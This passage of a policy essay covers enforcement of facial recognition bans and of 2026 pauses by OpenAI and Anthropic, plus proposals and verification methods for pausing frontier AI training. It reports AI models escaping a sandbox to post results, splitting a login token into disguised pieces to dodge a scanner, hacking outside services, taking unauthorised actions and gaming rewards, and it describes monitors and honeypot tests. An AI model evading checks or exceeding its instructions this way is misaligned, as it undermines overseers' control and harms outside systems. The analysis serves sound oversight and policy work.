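New York prosecutors similarly said that the fire marshal had acted on his own initiative after seeing the wanted picture. Morales found their accounts inconsistent and thought the emails suggested that the NYPD might have asked for the marshal's help. She also ruled that he had acted as an investigator, not a private citizen. He had used his department's software and email account, and New York's fire marshals are legally police officers.

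Police also argue that restrictions leave crimes unsolved. The best evidence is from New Orleans. Since October 2022, the approved route through Baton Rouge had helped in only one case that led to an arrest, while Project NOLA claims 34 arrests. Investigators complained that the official process was slow and often found nothing. In terms of the compliance inequality, s was low, a workaround took no more than a phone call, and officers had little reason to fear a penalty.

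However, the figure of 34 arrests overstates what police would have lost by obeying the ban. They might have made some of those arrests anyway, and the same sergeant said that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates his technology's role. In San Francisco, all five known searches found no matches, so those officers would have lost nothing by obeying. An arrest also doesn't show that police have the right person. Legal Aid has counted seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York over five years.

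### Whether broader wording helped

Officers in San Francisco and Austin broke bans that cover the results of other people's searches, so broad wording alone doesn't ensure compliance. The known numbers are lower there than in New Orleans, but they count different things: five requests in San Francisco, 13 sets of results in Austin and 34 arrests in New Orleans. Project NOLA also scanned the streets all day, while Leander's officer had to run each search by hand.

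The wording of the bans did affect what happened once the searches became public. San Francisco's spokesman conceded that the city's ban had been breached, while the New Orleans district attorney could maintain that there had been no breach there. A clear rule also gives prosecutors reason to be careful. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might rely on information obtained by violating San Francisco's ban.

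New York has not clearly closed the gap. The NYPD's revised policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), keeps the restriction on outside photographs. The 2023 version required approval from any one of three senior officials. The new one lists them with "and", so read literally it requires approval from all three. But its section on outside bodies covers searches they ask the NYPD to run and information that leaves the department, whereas the fire marshal's match came into the department from outside.

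A 2025 change to the city's disclosure law requires regular audits of facial recognition and a list of the outside bodies that receive NYPD surveillance data, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD turns public housing internet program into surveillance network*. An audit might uncover another search like the fire marshal's, but the list would not, because it covers only data that the NYPD gives to others. Campaigners want to go further, and bills introduced in the city council in 2026 would ban biometric surveillance by all of city government, including the fire department.

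### Use, possession, purchase and benefit

Suppose a city is drafting an order and wants to know which of three things its police could still do.

| The order forbids police to... | Run searches on a free app from another agency | Ask another force to run a search | Act on a match they didn't ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the system | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Possess the system | Forbidden if the app is on a police phone | Allowed | Allowed |
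| Use the system | Forbidden | Arguable | Probably allowed |
| Use the system or request searches | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Use the system or any information obtained from it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on buying is the easiest kind to check because purchases leave invoices, but it would not have stopped Project NOLA's free alerts, and it would not cover software that the federal government gives away. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a Homeland Security document with plans to give local police the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use.

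A ban that stops an agency from possessing a tool doesn't cover private owners. Police in Reno didn't need their own facial recognition system to arrest Jason Killinger, because they acted on a false match from a casino's system. Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project had taken up his case.

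A ban on benefiting from a partner's use of a tool leaves the fewest gaps, but it is the hardest to obey and to check. Mike Sena, who runs the fusion centre that serves San Francisco, said that if his analysts identified a possible murder suspect, they were "not going to just sit on it". An officer who opens an email naming the suspect can't then forget the name. Detectives may also receive a tip without knowing that software produced it, just as a military contractor may not know whether a product it bought uses Claude.

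Officials could instead forbid requests outright, and require police to record any match they receive without asking and disclose it to the defendant. Sena could then still send his murder lead. An arrangement like the one with Leander would also be easier to spot, since one officer's name would appear repeatedly in the records. Police could still leave a match out of the file, as New York's detective apparently did, so the rule would need a penalty for doing that.

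None of these wordings binds the partner, which is also why resellers could supply Claude to Chinese developers that Anthropic had shut out. An order can bind both sides only if it comes from someone with authority over both. Ricky Burgess, then a councilman in Pittsburgh, told his colleagues in 2020 that their ban was "window dressing" because the city's police could use facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, which the council didn't control. The city's police say they don't use it. A statewide ban like Vermont's can cover a city and its suburbs, but it can't stop federal agencies from running their own searches.

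## Developers that paused their own models

An AI developer controls both the staff who work on its unreleased models and the servers those models run on, whereas a city council can't give orders to the police in the next town. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. Their staff seem to have obeyed, and nobody has reported a workaround. But the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks, and much research continued during them. Each company bore the losses from its own pause, decided when to lift it and held nearly all the evidence about it.

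### A model that escaped its sandbox

OpenAI's first pause was of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The company had announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and some staff were using it under monitoring. It often tried to get around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and posted the results to GitHub. On another task, a scanner stopped it from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

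OpenAI then paused staff access to the model. Its engineers turned the failures into tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When they replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model could reach on the machine if it hadn't timed out.

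OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July. The company didn't say when the pause had begun, so its length is unknown, and it named no outside body that had reviewed the decision to restart. The GitHub post was the only trace outsiders could see. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people competing on the benchmark had already copied the model's method.

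The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing and for telling the public. He objected that a model willing to break its restrictions to finish a task is still misaligned, however well the monitors catch it. OpenAI had set itself the easier goal of making the model safe enough for limited use under supervision.

### The August pause in training

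OpenAI's next pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other services. On 7 August, the company said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety rules, first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

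OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes what the company had stopped. The table adds the date when the largest run later restarted.

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped right after the incident; a restricted form of code execution returned "fairly quickly" |
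| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Many Astra and cybersecurity research workloads | On hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Continued |

OpenAI didn't mention pausing pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The order didn't withdraw any model that customers were already using.

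Before restarting, OpenAI wanted better isolation between its models and the internet, wider monitoring and stronger evidence that the models behaved as intended. The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

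These are real drawbacks, but OpenAI published no threshold that outsiders could use to judge when the evidence of good behaviour was strong enough. It was also preparing to change the rules that had required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described plans for a new version of the framework, which OpenAI said would cover training as well as release. OpenAI still writes these rules itself, though the new version could be stricter.

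The large run restarted ten days after that announcement. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The order of events could mean that the company secured its most important work first, or that it restarted the work it most wanted to resume.

OpenAI offered some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. It built "honeypot" tests that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had designed these tests itself, with the July incident in mind. On 9 September, it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

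The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident, and the British government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. None of them is known to have verified that training had stopped. Training takes place inside a data centre, so outsiders cannot see it stop the way they can see a public model go offline.

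### Another pause within a month

On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. Hours earlier it had disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they posted public information from the financial regulator elsewhere on the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

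Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models had restarted, and that the company had barred internet access while training them.

OpenAI restarted its largest run before it had finished reviewing what its agents had been doing. The agents' behaviour dated from the summer, so it doesn't show that the August safeguards had failed. Some of the evidence came from Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Outside researchers can sometimes see what an escaped agent does on the public internet, even though they can't see a training run.

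### Mythos Preview between April and June

Anthropic's best-known restriction in 2026 was on the release of a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing. That month, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

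On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Models of this class were at least as dangerous by then as they had been when Mythos Preview was announced. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview was completing the same attack six times out of ten, and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, three times out of ten.

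The main change was that Fable 5 came with classifiers. Anthropic now restricted only Mythos 5, which lacked them. Whether this was a reversal depends on whether the classifiers protected the public as well as withholding the model had. The US government evidently doubted that they did, since its order three days later led Anthropic to shut down both models.

Anthropic had also spent the spring improving its own security, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. In April the company also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train, because staff couldn't vet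 new ones fast enough. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as letting a model pass by cheating.

Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview internally while withholding it from the public. It held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* noted that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. Withholding public access therefore didn't remove the risk that the model itself would do something harmful.

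### A pause that outsiders couldn't see

In mid-August Anthropic appeared to be carrying on while OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that because Anthropic had not committed to a pause, it would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most intellectual work.

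Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some training after Claude models, running without their usual safeguards in cybersecurity tests, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. For several weeks it stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It also paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties and, briefly, its own tests. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

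The two statements are compatible, because a developer can pause some training environments without pausing a model. But the partial pause was probably under way when the analyst made that comment, and rivals couldn't see it either. Anthropic later signed an eight-week agreement that let METR interview staff and read records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's task was to investigate the incidents, so it may not have checked the pause.

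### Models kept for internal use

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. A model can therefore become an embedded tool before anyone outside has tried it. Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company had no plans to release. But Anthropic was using both models "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

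"Heavily" could mean a quarter of the company's code or nearly all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given examples of their dependence. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest model had helped to train itself and that Anthropic's Cowork tool had built itself. These examples show that the models do important work, but measuring dependence would require knowing how much the company's research slows when staff lose access to them. OpenAI could have measured that during its pauses, but its accounts of them include no such figure.

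How much a developer gives up in such a pause depends on which models its staff can still use. The value of those older models is s in the compliance inequality. Anthropic's staff would have found Model 2 fairly easy to give up because it was only a modest improvement on Mythos 5. An order covering every Mythos-class model would have sent them back to Opus 4.6 or something similar, and Mythos Preview had been a much larger improvement on that model.

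Stopping all internal use would also slow the safety work needed to end the pause. Anthropic has its models attack its own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company used its strongest models to test the barriers it built around training in the autumn. It presumably exempted that work from the September pause or restarted it early. Such an exemption is sensible, but it keeps some of the most capable models running during a pause, on tasks that involve looking for ways to escape.

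*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

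The sources were anonymous, and a couple of dozen people can't show how common these views are in companies with thousands of staff. But the views do help explain why keeping a model in-house is tempting. The developer loses some sales but can still use the model in its research, and it doesn't have to protect the model from millions of outside users.

An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. That reply doesn't address the danger from models used internally, though OpenAI's pauses did cover some internal use.

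Anthropic's spokesperson has the stronger argument. The OpenAI model that got out of its sandbox to post on GitHub was in limited internal use at the time. Keeping the strongest models internal would prevent misuse by customers, but it would leave the developer exposed to its own models. It would also make it harder for outsiders to check compliance with a later stop order, since there would be no public service to shut down.

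### Whether a developer can stop when it wants to go on

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop particular work quickly. Nobody had to search for hidden copies or track down thousands of users. The slowdown on Astra is especially informative because it began with a test result and a rule written years earlier, before Astra had caused any known harm. In February, Anthropic even threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards.

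These pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for long. If a new model takes six months to develop, a two-week pause is about 8% of that time, and the company can spend it on other research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a lot of computing to alignment research and monitoring, according to thezvi. That is a better use of the time than starting another risky run, but it also means the company loses less progress during a short pause.

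OpenAI knew it would resume its training runs, just as the Korean volunteers who gave up chatbots knew they would get them back. Nobody fines a developer for lifting its own pause, so the expected fine, p × F, is close to zero, and the developer can restart the runs whenever it likes. A pause lasts only while the company fears another incident more than it minds the delay. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Both companies needed to reassure governments that their models were under control, but they also needed new products to impress investors.

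A restart does not always mean that a pause failed. If OpenAI stopped to build better sandboxes and then built them, the pause achieved its purpose, and a longer one might have added little. But a company that had lost patience could describe its restart in much the same words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

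OpenAI resumed within weeks each time, and Anthropic kept most of its training going throughout August. Neither company has therefore publicly faced the harder choice of whether to stay paused when safeguards keep failing and a rival releases something better.

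## Whether proposed pauses on more capable AI could be enforced

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to restart training, so people who want a longer or wider pause are looking for rules that a company can't lift on its own. A limit on training is in some ways easier to enforce than a ban on chatbots at work, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and they need large data centres to do it. But these companies compete with one another, some are in countries that distrust each other, and strong models are getting cheaper to train.

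### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, which it released in December. Elon Musk signed the letter and started xAI the same year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't yet training GPT-5. OpenAI may therefore have complied for a while, but probably because it had other plans, much as whalers kept to quotas that matched what they wanted to catch.

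The 2026 proposals come largely from inside the industry. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement did not call for a pause. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatures by early August. OpenAI supported the idea as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives the argument for acting early, which is that companies and governments won't be able to coordinate in a hurry if they have prepared nothing.

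In November, Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company that had finished a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

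The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose a new model would multiply the speed of research by k, and the company carries on with its older model during a wait of W days. The wait then delays the successor by

delay = W × (1 − 1/k)

A 75-day wait delays the new model's successor by about 12 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, 37 days if it doubles the speed, and 67 days if it makes research ten times as fast. If the successor would take 180 days with only the older model's help, the tenfold speedup would let the company finish it in 18 days without the wait and in about 86 days with it. The rule therefore delays a developer little until AI is doing most of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

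On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented the limits as compatible with building smarter AI for science and national security. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a developer that couldn't demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop. But until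 somebody fills in the missing details, the developer itself would judge whether it had demonstrated them.

A bill in Congress goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

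| Proposal | What would stop | Control point |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Still to be chosen |
| Amodei's outline | Training that the government blocks, and early use of a much stronger model in research | The developer's training and internal use, under a law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Progress past an agreed level without adequate safeguards | The developer's own decisions, under a shared commitment |
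| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for now all advanced development | A federal agency with power over developers |

Other drafts would let the government act at different times. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and let officials block unsafe models. A draft that Anthropic circulated in October would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). It would be hard to show that a danger is imminent in order to pause training, because nobody knows exactly what a half-trained model will be able to do. Amodei's November outline would let the government step in earlier than his company's October draft.

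### What a limit should measure

A shared limit needs a number that every developer can calculate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman adopted it. A language model reads a text and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, then

loss = −(average of ln p)

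perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower figures mean better prediction.

Developers can measure loss at the end of pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent, so a limit on loss could take effect early. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thought loss was a much better measure than the amount of computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

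Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports his numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 went through far more reinforcement learning and scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

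Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as strong, which would cost almost nothing. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. The surveyor who gave up Plume for a rival chatbot made a similar substitution, but here the substitute may be more dangerous than what it replaces. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to recent incidents.

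He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but nobody can take them until the model exists. A limit based on them could restrict the use of a dangerous model but couldn't stop a developer from making one. Restricting only public release wouldn't be enough either. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

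### How much past stop orders can tell us

If developers stopped training more capable models, their customers would keep the models they had, and nobody has built habits, prompts or contracts around a model that doesn't exist yet. Italians searched for VPNs, and Pentagon staff put off replacing Claude, because they were losing something they already used. Enforcers would also have to deal with only a few companies, as US officials did when they had Fable 5 switched off, rather than with everyone who uses AI. Most of the evidence about workers and crowd workers therefore has little bearing on a pause on training.

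The evidence about suppliers is more relevant. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, rival companies took over its work. A developer that paused alone could lose customers and investors in the same way, and it would know this in advance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other chooses. A developer that goes ahead wins the market if its rival pauses and avoids falling behind if its rival carries on.

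Developers' own research also slows somewhat when they give up a model, though stopping the next training run is less disruptive than giving up the models that already write their code. Amodei's waiting rule only requires them not to start depending on a new model straight away, which should be easier than taking one away later.

The compliance inequality still applies, with v now the value to the developer of continuing the forbidden training and s the value of whatever else it can do with its staff and chips. Suppose continuing is worth $20 billion more than the alternative. A $1 billion fine wouldn't deter the developer even if detection were certain. But if the company is worth $500 billion and the penalty is dissolution, a 5% chance of being caught means an expected loss of $25 billion, which is enough to deter it. The Sanders and Casar bill could therefore work with fairly poor detection,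 provided managers believed that a government would close a company whose models its own agencies use. They might not, and the penalty wouldn't deter a company outside American jurisdiction.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may also ban existing tools. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. If so, the new agency would have to take away tools that many people rely on, and the lessons from removing embedded tools would apply. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would spare most users, since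 few people outside the laboratories use AI to build better AI.

### Five developers or a hundred

A single breach could be enough to defeat a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a breach becomes more likely as more parties join. If each party complies with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all n comply is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 for five parties and 0.006 for a hundred. For a hundred parties to have the same chance of full compliance as five, each would have to comply with a probability of 0.997.

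Real developers don't decide independently. They watch each other and answer to some of the same governments, and a single event, such as a serious accident or a change of president, can alter all their decisions at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that enforcement is strong, in which case each party complies with probability 0.99, and a 10% chance that it is weak, in which case each complies with probability 0.59. Each party's overall probability of complying is still 0.95, because 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

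| Number of parties | All comply, if independent | All comply, if enforcement is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.33 |

Shared enforcement makes full compliance much more likely, but it also makes failures larger. With a hundred independent parties, we would expect about five breaches. With shared enforcement the average is also five, but if enforcement is weak, about 41 parties break the pause together. This roughly matches the prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that sees others restart has less reason to hold back.

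The calculation also wrongly treats every party as equally important. A breach by the leading developer matters far more than one by a firm two years behind. This favours a pause among a few leaders, at least at first, but even that is hard to arrange. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which described Altman presenting three pacing proposals to his staff, predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get all the leading developers to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back on its own as needed, but that enforcing safety commitments more widely requires international coordination.

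### Checking that training has stopped

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. The approaches deliberately overlap, so that anyone who defeats one still has to defeat the others. But the paper cautions that many of the necessary devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

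Enforcing a pause would start with a register of chips. Very few companies make the chips that train leading models, so a government could require them to record each buyer, and require buyers to report resales. The register would soon go out of date unless someone could check where the chips were. One method is to have a trusted server send a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A VPN can't make a distant chip seem closer, because relaying the message only delays the reply. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code. It also can't show whether a chip is training a model or running one for customers, since the same chips do both.

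Inspectors would therefore have to look inside data centres. The largest are hard to hide, since they need their own power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Finding out what happens inside without exposing the developer's secrets is harder. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep occasional records of a model's parameters during training and that developers save a log of how they trained it. An inspector could then pick random segments of the log, repeat the training from one saved point, and check whether the result matched the next. If 5% of the segments were false, checking 60 of them would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false segment. This method can catch lies about declared training but not training on chips that the developer never declared, which is why the register matters.

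A developer's own records would also reveal a secret training run, and since October some outsiders have been able to see them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

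Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are the most practical check now available on a pause by either company. If they can read internal messages and see which jobs are running, they could have confirmed whether Anthropic had stopped the training it said it stopped in August. They could also watch for early use of a new model in research, which no satellite or chip register would detect. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably send them away. Six people also can't follow everything in a company with thousands of employees. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar arrangements across the industry, but encouragement would do little to constrain a company that has something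 to hide.

Whistleblowers can report violations that evaluators didn't think to look for. If a secret training run needs 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 people it falls to 18%. When many people are involved, they are unlikely to all comply with a pause, but a breach is also harder to keep secret. Assuming independence again makes the estimate too high, because a company planning a breach would choose loyal staff, whose shares in the company might be worth millions.

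California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees who report catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that how the state applies the law will affect AI governance well beyond California. Over a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names, and others have spoken anonymously to reporters about unsafe models. This suggests that a secret training run at a large American laboratory would probably leak, though one in a country that imprisons people for leaking might not.

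### Smuggled chips and cheaper training

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the smuggling that followed suggests how many chips a register might miss. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, an inspector can't certify that a country has stopped training, because the count of undeclared chips might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

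How much smuggling matters depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs. Regulators often measure a training run in FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice might manage 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, so 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw around 42 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 3,000 chips for the same time and would draw about 4 megawatts, as much as an ordinary commercial data centre.

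Leading models need less computing to train than many people thought. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the world's most capable when released. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that he attributed much recent progress to better algorithms and said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, the figure already used in the European Union's AI Act.

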